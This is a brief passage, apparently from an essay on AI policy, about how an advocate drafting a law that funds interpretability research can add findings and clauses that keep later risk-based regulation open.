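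Similarly, an advocate who helps draft a law that funds interpretability can ask for a finding, next to the one about adoption, that opaque AI may endanger people who neither build nor buy it. She can also ask for a clause stating that the law does not limit later regulation. The trade association's lawyer would then have much less to quote. If the official she is working with wants to cut both, she learns before the funding arrives how he is likely to respond to a risk-based rule.
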